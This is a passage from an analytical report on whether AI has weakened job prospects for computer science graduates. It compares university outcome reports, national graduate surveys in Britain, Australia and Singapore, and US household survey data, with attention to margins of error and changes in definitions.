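The timing of the decline at James Madison does not fit a simple AI explanation. The share working was the same in the classes of 2023 and 2025, so the lasting part of the decline had happened by the class of 2023. That class was the first to look for work after ChatGPT appeared, and many of its students had already been through the main recruiting season by then. The share still looking for work later more than halved in the year when coding tools improved most. However, the low starting point is harder to attribute to the 2022 boom, because the class of 2021 graduated during the pandemic, when graduates nationally were doing worse.

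### A comparison within one university

Virginia Tech publishes the same figures for each major and for the whole university, so its computing graduates can be compared with other students who had the same careers office and answered the same survey. Its *First Destination Report* for 2021–22 shows 16% of computer science graduates still looking for work, even in that exceptionally good year. The university knew the outcomes of only 54% of its computer science graduates.

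The next two years of results for business information technology, a related major, allow a small difference-in-differences test. The share of those graduates looking for work rose from 11.0% in 2022–23 to 14.8% in 2023–24, while the share across the whole university rose from 17.0% to 20.7%. Both rose by almost four points, so the relative change was about zero. The major has only a few hundred graduates and mixes business with computing, so the test couldn't have detected a small effect. Still, a newspaper article on that major alone could have attributed the rise to AI, even though graduates across the university were having the same trouble.

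The remaining programs offer less data for comparison. Kumar (2025) reports in *UP computer science grads face cooling job market* that at the University of Portland, a private university in Oregon, 81% of computer science graduates in the class of 2023 had what the university calls a positive outcome and 19% were still looking. Kumar describes this as roughly on par with national averages of 84.8% and 13.9%, but those averages appear to cover all subjects, and computing graduates nationally used to do better than average. At the University of Wisconsin–Stout, a regional public university, *2022–2023 First Destination Outcomes* shows that 88% of computer science graduates were in work or further study, compared with 98% and 100% for two related technology degrees.

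Wellesley College, a selective women's college near Boston, reports one combined rate for five classes. The rate was 96% in both *Computer Science Department First Destinations (2020-2024 Graduates)* and *Computer Science Department First Destinations (2021-2025 Graduates)*, which have four classes in common. If the classes were of equal size and the newest had a rate ten points below that of the one it replaced, the combined rate would fall by only two points.

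### Ten programs side by side

The table shows percentages of graduates whose outcomes are known, except for UMass Amherst, where the percentages are of the whole class. Georgia's figures for work include internships and part-time jobs. In the last column, Maryland counts both graduates without a placement and those who had not settled their plans, while Virginia Tech counts only those looking for work.

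| Program | Class | Outcomes known | In work | Further study | Still looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, computer science | 2023 | 562 of 840 (67%) | 84.7% | 11.2% | 3.9% |
| University of Maryland, computer science | 2024 | 687 of 959 (72%) | 80.5% | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| University of Maryland, computer science | 2025 | 906 of 1,188 (76%) | 78.5% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| Michigan State University, computer science and computational data science | 2023 | 270, rate not given | 77.0% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
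| Michigan State University, same majors | 2024 | 241, rate not given | 78.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Michigan State University, same majors | 2025 | 292, rate not given | 72.3% | 20.5% | 6.8% |
| University of Georgia, computer science | 2022 | 212 of 290 (73%) | 86.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| University of Georgia, computer science | 2024 | 190 of 280 (68%) | 67.4% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| University of Georgia, computer science | 2025 | 248 of 389 (64%) | 68.5% | 16.1% | 14.9% |
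| James Madison University, computer science | 2021 | 85 of 109 (78%) | 91.8% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| James Madison University, computer science | 2023 | 93 of 121 (77%) | 78.4% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| James Madison University, computer science | 2024 | 97 of 128 (76%) | 74.2% | 7.2% | 18.6% |
| James Madison University, computer science | 2025 | 125 of 157 (80%) | 78.4% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| UMass Amherst, computer science and informatics | 2023 | Class of 499 | 52% | 21% | – |
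| UMass Amherst, computer science and informatics | 2025 | About 465 of 517 (90%) | 41% | 32% | 16% |
| Virginia Tech, computer science | 2022 | 208 of 385 (54%) | 67.3% | 14.4% | 15.9% |
| Virginia Tech, business information technology | 2023 | 328 of 475 (69%) | 80.2% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Virginia Tech, business information technology | 2024 | 256 of 387 (66%) | 77.7% | 4.3% | 14.8% |
| University of Portland, computer science | 2023 | Small sample | 81%, with study | – | 19% |
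| UW-Stout, computer science | 2023 | Class of 75 | 88%, with study | – | – |
| Wellesley College, computer science | 2020–24 | – | 77.6% | 18.3% | 3.7% |
| Wellesley College, computer science | 2021–25 | – | 78.7% | 17.3% | 3.9% |

Every program with results from both before and after 2024 had a smaller share of graduates in work in 2025 than in its earliest class, except Wellesley, where the share in overlapping groups was the same to within a point. The share still looking for work changed less consistently. Between the classes of 2024 and 2025, it fell at Maryland, Michigan State and James Madison, where the share in further study rose by between four and eight points. At Georgia, the share still looking rose by about three points and the share in further study fell by about three. This is what one would expect if some graduates were choosing between a master's degree and a longer job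 search, but four departments are too few to establish that.

These results only partly support The Economist's extension to 2025. In the same year, the share of graduates in work fell by two percentage points at Maryland and nearly six at Michigan State, but rose by four at James Madison. Georgia's full-time rate fell by four points. None of the four rates fell by as much as the eight points The Economist reported, although its figure also covers other exposed fields and counts only full-time jobs, which three of these departments do not report separately.

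Salaries at the same departments look better than employment, but the comparison is probably misleading. Maryland's median salary for full-time jobs rose from $105,000 for the class of 2024 to $119,000 for 2025, and Georgia's rose from $80,000 to $84,000 between the classes of 2022 and 2025. The Georgia figure for 2022 is based on 15 people. The bigger problem is that only graduates with jobs have salaries. If a weak market mostly shuts out those who would have taken lower-paid jobs, the median rises even if no employer pays more.

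### Small numbers and selective publication

Many of the differences in the table could be luck. The usual margin of error for a random sample gives a rough idea of how much:

margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of graduates with a given outcome and n is the number whose outcomes the college knows. In James Madison's class of 2024, 18.6% were still looking, with a margin of about eight points either way based on 97 known outcomes. At Maryland in 2025, the share was 5.3%, with a margin of about one and a half points based on 906 known outcomes. The margin for a change between two classes is larger than for either class alone. At Michigan State, the margin for the change in the share working is about seven points, so the 4.7-point fall could easily be chance. Georgia's 24-point fall in full-time work is about three times its margin. The formula does not account for non-response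 bias, and graduates who answer are not a random sample.

Percentages for small majors mean very little. In James Madison's information technology class of 2025, 25% were still looking for work, but that was two of the eight graduates whose outcomes the university knew, out of 16 in total. At Georgia, the 4% still looking in the computer systems engineering class of 2024 was one person out of 23.

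Selective publication is harder to measure. A department can announce a good year on its website and say nothing about a bad one, or replace a full breakdown with a single combined rate. Nothing suggests that any of these ten did so on purpose, but the results seem to vary with how they are published. Georgia, James Madison and Virginia Tech publish a standard set of figures across majors, good or bad, and at all three the share of computer science graduates still looking reached 15% or more in at least one class. Maryland publishes its results as news stories, and its share never rose much above 7%. Its graduates may simply be in greater demand because Washington's government and defense employers are nearby. Even so, a table that relied more on departments' own announcements would show a healthier market, and adding more such departments would not correct the bias.

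## National graduate surveys in Britain, Australia, Singapore and Canada

Britain, Australia and Singapore each have a single survey with the same questions for graduates of every university it covers, so universities cannot choose their own definition of success. The national results come out in bad years as well as good ones. Canada leaves education to its provinces, and British Columbia runs its own survey.

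| Survey | When graduates answer | Latest class | Replies | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate Outcomes (Britain) | About 15 months after finishing | 2023/24 | 32% complete | – |
| Graduate Outcomes Survey (Australia) | Four to six months after finishing | 2025 survey | Over 120,000 people | New definition of the labor force |
| Graduate Employment Survey (Singapore) | About six months after final exams | 2025 | 72.4% | Accepted job offers count as "secured employment" |
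| British Columbia's survey | Two years after finishing | 2023 | – | – |

The surveys differ most in how long after graduation they are conducted. A student who left a British university in summer 2024 answered around fall 2025, about the same time as a Singaporean who had finished in spring 2025. The latest British and Singaporean results therefore describe the same period but different graduating classes, and the British graduates had had nine more months to find a job.

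British Columbia's latest results cover people who graduated in 2023, the first class to look for work after ChatGPT appeared. Because the survey took place two years after graduation, it counted graduates who found a programming job after a year of searching as employed, just like those who started work the week after commencement. A two-year survey can show whether a bad start lasts, but it provides little information about first jobs, and the class of 2025 will not reach the two-year mark until 2027.

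### High computing unemployment in Britain

HESA tries to contact every graduate for its Graduate Outcomes survey. For the class of 2022/23 that meant 917,610 people, according to HESA's *88% of 2022/23 graduates in work or further study*. A research company collects the answers, so universities have no part in deciding who counts as employed. HESA also asks graduates about job quality, which American colleges mostly do not. In the class of 2022/23, 65% agreed that they were using what they had learned.

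The table gives the results for all subjects as percentages of everyone who answered. The second column shows when most of the class, which finished in the summer, would have answered.

| Class | Mostly surveyed in | Full-time work | Any work | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | Fall 2021 | 57% | – | – |
| 2020/21 | Fall 2022 | 61% | – | – |
| 2021/22 | Fall 2023 | 61% | 83% | – |
| 2022/23 | Fall 2024 | 59% | 82% | 6% |
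| 2023/24 | Fall 2025 | 57% | 81% | 7% |

The share of graduates in full-time work did not fall in the first year after ChatGPT's release. It then fell by two percentage points in each of the next two years, returning to the level of a class that graduated during the pandemic. Times Higher Education's *Drop in graduate employment ‘a cooling, not a collapse’* reports that median pay for full-time workers still rose in the latest year, from £28,500 to £30,000. HESA includes graduates in further study in the denominator when it calculates unemployment. Counting only those working or looking for work would raise the latest rate from 7% to about 8%.

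Computing has by far the highest unemployment of any subject. Wonkhe, a British news site on higher education, found that nearly 10% of computing graduates with first degrees in the class of 2023/24 were unemployed 15 months after finishing. Wonkhe also points out that the high rate predates ChatGPT, which weakens the case for blaming AI, even though computing is the subject most exposed to it. In 2016 a government-commissioned review led by the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt examined the high unemployment among computing graduates, using an older survey that reached them after six months.

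So AI cannot be the original reason that British computing graduates do badly. It could still have made things worse, but only the change since 2022 bears on that. *A cooling not a collapse*, by Charlie Ball, who studies the graduate labor market at Jisc, the organization that HESA belongs to, offers some indirect evidence on the latest year. It reports that the subjects with the largest falls in full-time employment were geography, journalism and media, and agriculture. AI could plausibly have hurt journalism, but it is hard to see why it would have hurt geography and agriculture more than computing.

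The high unemployment rate among Britain's computing graduates may partly reflect their backgrounds. Unemployment among first-degree graduates from the most deprived fifth of areas is nearly 9%, compared with about 5.5% for the least deprived fifth. If computing courses recruit more heavily from poorer areas than other courses do, their graduates would have higher unemployment even if employers treated all degrees alike. This could explain only part of the gap, because computing's rate is higher than even that of the most deprived fifth.

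Ball thinks a sluggish economy explains the national decline better than AI does. After the pandemic, employers short of workers recruited graduates faster than the economy grew, and they have since become cautious. He notes that unemployment among recent graduates stayed above 8% for several years during the last recession. That comparison makes today's market look a little better than it should, because graduates were then surveyed six months after finishing their degrees and are now surveyed after 15 months, when they have had longer to find work. His evidence also covers all subjects together, so it could hide a large effect on computing.

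AI may also be affecting how graduates find jobs. Wonkhe reports that graduates are using AI tools to write and send applications automatically, and that this has slowed recruitment at employers swamped with passable applications. This delay would raise unemployment among graduates in every subject. A difference-in-differences comparison between computing and other subjects would therefore miss most of this effect of AI.

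The main weakness of the British data is the response rate. Only 32% of the latest class gave complete answers, down from 35% the year before. HESA's figure of 39% for 2022/23 is higher, presumably because it counts every usable reply. By the formula for non-response bias, each point of difference between the rates for graduates who reply and those who don't puts the British result 0.68 points away from the true rate, compared with 0.28 points in Singapore. HESA's research found that this bias does not seriously distort the results, according to Wonkhe. Still, a one-point rise in unemployment is small for a survey that two-thirds of graduates don't complete.

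### Australia's new definition of the labor force

QILT, the program that runs Australia's official student and graduate surveys, conducts its *Graduate Outcomes Survey* in three rounds a year, in November, February and May. Most Australian students finish their degrees at the end of the calendar year, so a result labeled 2024 mostly describes people who finished in late 2023. The survey counts graduates as employed full-time if they work at least 35 hours a week across all their jobs, such as 20 hours in a shop and 15 as a tutor.

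For undergraduates in all subjects, the full-time employment rate fell from 79.0% in the 2023 survey to 74.0% in 2024, then rose to 75.4% in 2025. The five-point fall was larger than any single-year change in Britain's recent figures. According to Future Campus' *Graduate trends*, Jason Clare, Australia's education minister, said that the fall matched a softening in the wider labor market and that full-time employment was still higher than before the pandemic.

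QILT attributes the 2025 rise to a change that year in Australia's definition of the labor force, so it probably isn't a recovery. As with the American career outcomes rate, leaving people out of the denominator raises the figure even if no more graduates find jobs. For example, if 740 of 1,000 graduates in the labor force work full-time, the rate is 74.0%. If a new definition removes 19 of those who don't work full-time, the rate rises to 75.4% (740 divided by 981), which would account for the whole increase.

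The same problem affects any comparison between years before and after the definition changed. The published rate fell by 3.6 points between 2023 and 2025, but it might have fallen by five points or more under the old definition. The all-subjects rate also does not show whether the job market was weak for programmers in particular or for everyone.

Australian students choosing a degree are likely to see even smoother figures, because ComparED, the official website for comparing courses, combines the three most recent years of the survey to make its results more reliable. That is sensible for small courses, but a decline takes longer to show, as it does in Wellesley College's five-class rate. Publication is also slower than in 2021, when the government released the results in the same year it collected them, according to Andrew Norton, a higher-education researcher at Monash University.

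### Computing graduates in Singapore

Of the four countries, Singapore has the best evidence on computing. Its six publicly funded universities jointly survey all their graduates, and the Ministry of Education publishes a yearly figure for "information and digital technologies", which includes computer science, information systems, information security and data science degrees. The 2022 survey, which covered the four universities that then reported together, is an excellent baseline because it asked what graduates were doing on November 1, 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release.

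The main measure is full-time permanent employment, which means working at least 35 hours a week in a permanent job or on a contract of a year or more. The rate is the share of graduates working or looking for work, so it excludes those in further study. In the table, the lead is the computing rate minus the rate for all courses.

| Class | Computing, full-time permanent | All courses, full-time permanent | Computing's lead, in points | Computing, median monthly pay | All courses, median monthly pay |
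|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 91.7% | 81.2% | 10.5 | S$4,100 | S$3,500 |
| 2019 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0 | S$4,400 | S$3,600 |
| 2020 | 87.3% | 69.8% | 17.5 | S$4,760 | S$3,700 |
| 2021 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 9.7 | S$5,000 | S$3,800 |
| 2022 | 93.5% | 87.5% | 6.0 | S$5,625 | S$4,200 |
| 2023 | 87.6% | 84.1% | 3.5 | S$5,500 | S$4,313 |
| 2024 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3.3 | S$5,500 | S$4,500 |
| 2025 | 78.3% | 74.4% | 3.9 | S$5,500 | S$4,500 |

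The figures up to 2022 and the 2023 figures for all courses cover four universities, and the rest cover all six. The difference matters little for computing. Singapore's Ministry of Education first gave a 2022 rate of 93.5% for the four universities and later gave 92.7% for the six. The response rate has stayed between 72% and 79% since 2020, so changes in who replies are unlikely to explain much.

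In the six-university figures, the full-time permanent employment rate for computing graduates fell by 14.4 percentage points between the classes of 2022 and 2025. The 2025 rate was nine points lower than for the class that graduated into the pandemic. The rate for all courses fell by 13.1 points over the same three years, so computing's decline was only about a point larger.

The result is different if the comparison starts from 2019. Since then, the rate for computing has fallen 14 points, while the rate for all courses has fallen only seven. The starting year matters because the boom of 2021 and 2022 helped other graduates a great deal, but computing graduates already had a rate of 93% and little room to improve. When the boom ended, the rate for computing fell along with the rest, even though it had gained little from the boom.

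A computing degree has not protected graduates in this slump the way it did during the pandemic. NTU's *Fresh University Graduates Continue to Find Jobs Amid COVID-19* (2021) shows that the rate for all courses fell by 12 points between the classes of 2019 and 2020, while the rate for computing fell by only five. Overall employment rose that year, but only because the government put many graduates into paid traineeships. The pandemic slump was unusual, though, because everyone suddenly needed more software.

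However, AI doesn't explain the timing well. Computing's lead over the average shrank from 11 points in 2019 to six by November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and to 3.5 a year later. It has barely changed since, although AI became much better at writing code in 2024 and 2025. If AI were steadily replacing junior programmers in Singapore, the lead should have kept shrinking in those two years.

### Which courses lost most in Singapore

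Comparing computing with particular groups of courses instead of the average shows how much a difference-in-differences estimate depends on the comparison group. These figures come from the ministry's two latest tables and cover the same six universities.

| Group of courses | Full-time permanent, 2022 | Full-time permanent, 2025 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, design and media | 70.2% | 50.0% | −20.2 |
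| Engineering | 89.4% | 72.1% | −17.3 |
| Information and digital technologies | 92.7% | 78.3% | −14.4 |
| Business | 90.7% | 77.8% | −12.9 |
| Sciences | 80.5% | 69.1% | −11.4 |
| Built environment | 89.5% | 78.2% | −11.3 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 80.4% | 70.7% | −9.7 |
| Health sciences | 94.8% | 89.2% | −5.6 |

Computing lost nearly nine points relative to health sciences but gained almost three relative to engineering. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. Hospitals need nurses whatever happens to the economy, so health graduates would have done better than programmers in an ordinary downturn too. Engineers are a better match because their jobs also depend on business conditions, but AI may be affecting their work as well.

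The fall in engineering weakens the case that AI caused the fall in computing. Nearly half of engineering's fall came between the classes of 2022 and 2023, when engineering lost eight points and computing five. AI tools were far weaker then than they are now, and civil and mechanical engineers had less use for them than programmers did.

An AI explanation might fit arts, design and media better. Twelve points of the 20-point fall over three years came in the last year, when AI could produce passable images and copy. But about half of the three-year fall was a shift to part-time, temporary or freelance work, which has always been common in these fields. The share with any job fell by 10.6 points, almost exactly as much as in computing.

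Outcomes also differ widely within computing. At the National University of Singapore, 84.1% of computer science graduates in the class of 2025 had full-time permanent jobs, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education. The rate was 92.1% in information systems, which combines computing with business, and 65.1% in data science and analytics. A typical computer science graduate in full-time permanent work earned S$6,400 a month, compared with S$5,500 for computing graduates nationally. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since the smaller degrees have few graduates.

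### Accepted offers in the 2025 figures

Singapore's 2025 results are easy to misread because the survey changed how it classifies some graduates. Before 2025, it counted graduates as unemployed if they had accepted a job but not yet started it, or were setting up a business. Since 2025, it has put both groups in a new category called "secured employment", according to CNA's *Fewer fresh graduates found work within 6 months in 2025* (2026).

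The ministry now publishes three measures side by side. For computing graduates in the class of 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Education shows that 88.4% had secured employment, 84.2% were actually working and 78.3% had full-time permanent jobs. Someone who took the old employment rate for the class of 2024, which was 86.5%, and compared it with the first of the new figures would find a rise of about two points. On a consistent definition, both secured employment and actual employment fell by more than two points. The rule change does not affect the figures for full-time permanent jobs. (One of the six universities also moved its survey from March to November in 2025, which may have shifted the results slightly.)

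Of the computing graduates in the labor force in 2025, 5.9% were in part-time, temporary or freelance work, up from 2.2% in 2022. Another 4.2% had a job or business about to start. The rest of those without permanent jobs, 11.6%, had no work arranged, up from 6.9% in 2023.

That 11.6% is slightly worse than the 11.1% for all courses. Computing graduates in Singapore are still more likely than average to have a full-time permanent job, but the share with no job or offer is no longer below average. Much of their remaining lead exists because few of them settle for part-time or temporary work.

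### Pay and possible causes in Singapore

Across six universities in Singapore, median pay for computing graduates has been S$5,500 a month for four classes in a row. Prices rose over that period, so that salary buys less than it did. Pay for all graduates rose from S$4,200 to S$4,500.

Computing still pays best among the groups in the ministry's table, but its advantage has shrunk since 2022. The typical computing graduate earned 22% more than the typical graduate in 2019, 34% more in 2022 and 22% more in 2025. The pay gap is back where it was before the technology boom, as one would expect if the boom had simply ended. But computing graduates' lead in employment has fallen from 11 percentage points in 2019 to about four now. This may be because employers kept the salaries they had promised during the boom and hired fewer people at them.

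When fewer of the class of 2024 found full-time work, Maybank economist Chua Hak Bin pointed to job cuts at technology giants and global banks, and said AI could reduce demand for graduates in certain fields (Chan, 2025, *Fewer uni graduates in 2024 found full-time work*). Kelvin Seah, an economist at the National University of Singapore, thought the fall might be a "temporary short-term fluctuation". The class of 2025 did worse still, which makes this explanation less likely.

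A generally weak economy is also a less convincing explanation in Singapore than in Britain. Singapore's economy grew by 4.4% in 2024, and overall unemployment was only 1.9% at the end of the year. Employers were hiring fewer beginners but were not cutting jobs in general. The universities attribute the weaker outcomes to fewer vacancies, slower staff turnover and economic uncertainty in their joint announcement, published as SUSS's *More Support for Graduates in Seeking Employment as Employment Outcomes Dip* (2026), and name information and communications as one sector where hiring was subdued. When fewer people change jobs, fewer positions open up for newcomers, even if almost everyone with a job keeps it.

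Officials had given a similar explanation for polytechnic graduates, who hold diplomas below degree level. In a parliamentary answer published in the Leader of the Opposition's *Assessment of Employment Landscape for Polytechnic Graduates in 2025* (2025), they acknowledged higher unemployment among diploma holders in engineering and digital technologies and suggested that a cyclical downturn in the technology sector could be the cause. Neither statement includes evidence that would distinguish a downturn from an effect of AI.

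At least some of Singapore's decline is due to graduates taking longer to find work. Six months after their exams, 87% of the class of 2024 were working, two percentage points fewer than in the class of 2023. A year after their exams, 95% of each class had wage records. But a wage record shows only that somebody has a job, not what kind of job it is, and the figures cover graduates of all subjects.

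### How the countries compare

In Britain, Australia and Singapore, graduates in general are finding less full-time work than they did at the recent peak. How computing graduates compare with others varies widely by country. In Singapore, they used to do far better than average and now do slightly better. In Britain, they had the highest unemployment of any subject before ChatGPT and still do. Programmers in both countries got the same AI tools at about the same time, so the difference in where computing graduates rank must have other causes, such as how selective the courses are and what local employers want.

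The declines also started at different times. Singapore's rate for all courses had already fallen by November 2023. Australia's fell between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and Britain's held steady until autumn 2023, then dropped over the following year. Some of this difference is due to survey timing, because British graduates have 15 months to recover from a slow start before they are surveyed, so a slump would take longer to appear in their results. The rest probably reflects local economic conditions.

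Pay in computing follows a more consistent pattern. In Singapore, as in the United States, computing graduates still earn the most, but their lead over other graduates has narrowed.

At several American universities, more computing graduates went on to master's degrees as fewer found jobs. The evidence from Singapore and Britain doesn't show a similar rise in further study. In Singapore, the share of all graduates who were working or looking for work rose from 90.7% to 92.2% in the latest year, so a smaller share were studying or taking time off. In Britain, Ball describes further study as steady, and Wonkhe describes it as falling. But British master's degrees usually take a year, so many graduates who started one because they couldn't find work would have finished by the time the survey reached them.

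## American household surveys of young graduates

The United States has no national graduate survey like those in Britain and Singapore, but two federal household surveys include young graduates. The American Community Survey (ACS) runs all year and produces annual results. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is monthly and provides the official unemployment rate.

Both surveys sample home addresses instead of a list of alumni, so they can reach graduates who ignored every email from their college's careers office. Someone else in the household can also answer for them. Everyone gets the same questions, however their college defines success, and people without a job generally count as unemployed only if they have looked for one in the past four weeks. Federal law requires households to answer the ACS, which helps keep its response rate well above that of most college surveys.

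Household surveys still miss some graduates with poor outcomes. Associated Press reporters Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) write in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that international students have enrolled in computer science in large numbers and generally need an employer to sponsor a work visa if they want to stay. Those who can't find a sponsor and go home are no longer in any American household that could be surveyed.

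### Age groups instead of graduating classes

Neither survey groups people by graduating class, so researchers use age instead. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose figures appear in most news stories on the subject, defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Someone who finishes college at 22 stays in that group for six years, so the 2024 figures cover roughly the classes of 2019 to 2024, four of which graduated before ChatGPT appeared.

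Grouping six graduating classes into one age group dilutes any change that affects only the newest graduates. If unemployment rose by six percentage points in the class of 2024 and stayed the same in the other five, the group's rate would rise by only one point. The age group also includes people in their second or third job. When a technology company lays off programmers with four years' experience, unemployment among "recent graduates" goes up, even if first jobs are as easy to find as before.

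The ACS asks graduates what subject their bachelor's degree was in. The CPS asks for their highest qualification but not its subject, so it cannot show the unemployment rate for computing graduates, as the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, points out in *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. But CPS data come out sooner and already cover the summer of 2026, while the New York Fed's latest figures by major are for 2024.

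Researchers who use the CPS often substitute occupation for degree subject, but the Economic Innovation Group estimates that only about 30% of workers in computer occupations majored in computer and information sciences. Occupation is especially unhelpful for studying people looking for a first job, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by the last job they held (*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, 2025). An unemployed computer-science graduate whose only job was in a café counts as a café worker, and one who has never worked has no occupation.

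### Unemployment among computing majors

The New York Fed publishes figures for 73 majors, usually each February, from the latest ACS data. Its table shows only one year at a time. The 2025 release, which used 2023 data, put unemployment at 6.1% for computer science and 7.5% for computer engineering (Ngo, 2025, *US computer engineering grads face double the unemployment rate of art history*). In the 2026 release, the 2024 rates were 7.0% and 7.8% (Ngo, 2026, *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*). Only anthropology had a higher rate than computer engineering.

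For an earlier baseline, the Economic Innovation Group combined the six majors that the ACS classifies as computer and information sciences. Hollingsworth and Forster published a separate estimate, probably based on the 2024 data, for computer science and computer engineering together.

| Graduates aged 22 to 27 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (New York Fed) | – | 6.1% | 7.0% |
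| Computer engineering (New York Fed) | – | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Six computing majors (Economic Innovation Group) | Just under 4% | Just under 6% | – |
| Computer science and computer engineering (Hollingsworth and Forster) | – | – | About 7.1% |

The Associated Press figure lies between the New York Fed's two rates for 2024, as expected if both sources used the same survey answers. It is therefore a useful summary of the 2024 data but does not independently confirm them.

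News reports usually compare these rates with an average for all recent graduates, such as the 5.6% that Ngo gives for the 2026 release. That average appears to come from the CPS and to describe 2025. *The job market outlook for recent graduates* (Harrington, 2026) gives the same 5.6% for that year, along with 7.8% for all workers aged 22 to 27 and 4.2% for workers of all ages. The 1.4-point gap between computer science and the average therefore compares figures from different surveys and different years. Computing graduates probably do have above-average unemployment, but the size of the gap is less certain than a figure of 1.4 points implies.

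### The margin of error for one major

The ACS is very large, but it includes few young people with any particular degree. Using the survey's own weights, the Economic Innovation Group calculated a 95% range of about 4% to 11% for the 7.5% unemployment rate in computer engineering. That range is wide enough to include the rates expected in both a boom and a severe recession. The range was 2% to 12% for physics and zero to 13% for public policy.

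The range for computer science should be narrower because many more people study it. Hollingsworth and Forster count about 362,000 recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering in 2024. The public ACS file contains about one in every hundred Americans, so the 7.1% probably rests on some 3,600 people. The simple formula for a random sample gives:

margin = 2 × √(0.071 × 0.929 ÷ 3,600) = about 0.9 points

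This margin is too small, because the ACS is not a simple random sample and some answers carry more weight than others. One way to correct it is to use computer engineering, for which the Economic Innovation Group found a margin of 3.5 points. If the 7.1% is an average of the New York Fed's 7.0% and 7.8%, about one in eight of these graduates studied computer engineering, or around 450 people in the survey. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.5 points for a group that size. Raising the margin for the two majors combined by the same proportion gives about 1.2 points, which puts unemployment between 6% and a little over 8%.

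By the same method, the margin of error for a change between two years in computer science alone is a little under two percentage points. The rise from 6.1% to 7.0% is about half that and could easily be chance. The earlier rise of about two points across the six computing majors is more likely to be real, since a sample of similar size would have a margin of roughly one and a half points.

In these data, the evidence is therefore strongest for an increase between 2022 and 2023. That was the first year after ChatGPT's release, but it also followed an exceptional hiring boom, and AI tools could still do little programming on their own. The ACS figures don't rule out a further rise in 2024 caused by better tools, because they are too imprecise to detect a rise of less than about two points.

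Sampling error also affects the widely reported rankings of majors by unemployment rate. Among 73 majors, many of them small, a few will have very high or very low rates in any year by chance. Art history's 3% in 2023, which reporters contrasted with computing, could be one of these. Computer science has a sample several times larger, so it is much less likely to rank near the top by chance alone.

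### Computing graduates who find work

Computing graduates have one of the highest unemployment rates of any degree subject, but they rank among the best on other measures from the same survey. The New York Fed counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically doesn't require a degree, based on a federal survey of the education each occupation needs. Ngo reports that fewer than 20% of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering were underemployed, compared with 42% of all recent graduates.

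If 7% of computer-science graduates in the labor force are unemployed and fewer than 20% of the rest are underemployed, at least 74% have a job that needs a degree. For all recent graduates, the share is about 55%, based on 5.6% unemployment and 42% underemployment. An art history graduate may well find a job sooner than a computer-science graduate, but that job is less likely to need a degree.

The difference suggests that some computing graduates are unemployed because they are holding out for a better job. Ngo reports that Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Business Insider that many will wait because technology pays more than most industries. Waiting is easier for graduates with savings or parents who can support them. Graduates' willingness to wait doesn't explain why the wait has become longer, but it does mean that a percentage point of unemployment may involve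 less hardship in computer science than in a major whose graduates take whatever job they can get.

Pay remains high too. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, found that wages were highest for graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, which include computing. In NACE's winter 2026 salary survey, employers projected an average starting salary of $81,535 for computer-science graduates in the class of 2026, the highest for any bachelor's degree. This is below the $88,907 that the class of 2024 reported, but employers' projections are not comparable with graduates' reports, so the difference is not evidence of a pay cut.

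Eckhardt and Goldschlag also tested whether computing graduates were being pushed into other lines of work, such as from software development into retail management. They used the ACS to compare the occupations of young computing graduates before the pandemic with those in 2023 and 2024. The overwhelming majority worked in computer and mathematical occupations in both periods, and the share fell by less than one percentage point. The share in computing graduates' three most common occupation groups also changed little, and a broader measure showed little change in the overall mix of occupations.

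This is good evidence against a mass exit from computing, but it compares only the jobs graduates hold, so it does not show how many have none. "Computer and mathematical" is also a very wide category, which still includes someone who hoped to develop software and ended up on a help desk. The result is therefore compatible with the LinkedIn finding that a smaller share of new computer-science graduates become software engineers, since that finding concerns one job title and people at the very start of their careers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also suggest that young graduates may stay unemployed for longer rather than leave their field, which would produce both rising unemployment and a stable mix of occupations.

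The share of all young computing graduates with a job avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't rise when people stop looking for work. According to the Economic Innovation Group, it was 90% in 2023, more than a percentage point lower than in 2022 but higher than in any year of the decade before the pandemic. Hollingsworth and Forster found that the population of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering had tripled in a decade, so even with unemployment at 7.1%, the number with jobs was far higher than ten years earlier.

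After the boom, the number of graduates aged 22 to 27 in computer occupations was flat for much of 2023 and 2024 and may then have begun to rise again, according to the Economic Innovation Group, which used Current Population Survey data. Over the five years since the pandemic began, the number still grew four times as fast as young graduates' overall employment, as it had in the five years before.

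Burning Glass's preliminary comparison of majors still ranked young computer-science graduates above most others, despite a clear deterioration, and its data run a year later than the New York Fed's. Burning Glass's president told The Washington Post, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the belief that these graduates were professionally doomed was "very much exaggerated". His ranking is easier to reconcile with the New York Fed's, in which computer science has the fifth-highest unemployment, if prospects include the kind of job a graduate gets. Computing graduates do far better than average on that measure, though worse than average on unemployment.

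### The summer of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They used the CPS to estimate unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer studying and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. This group is closer to first-time job-seekers than the New York Fed's, because it is younger and excludes people with master's degrees.

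Fairlie and Wu looked only at June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market. In earlier years, unemployment in this group was nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. Comparing the summer of 2026 with an annual average would therefore include a rise that happens every year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year when enough employers used AI for an effect to be visible.

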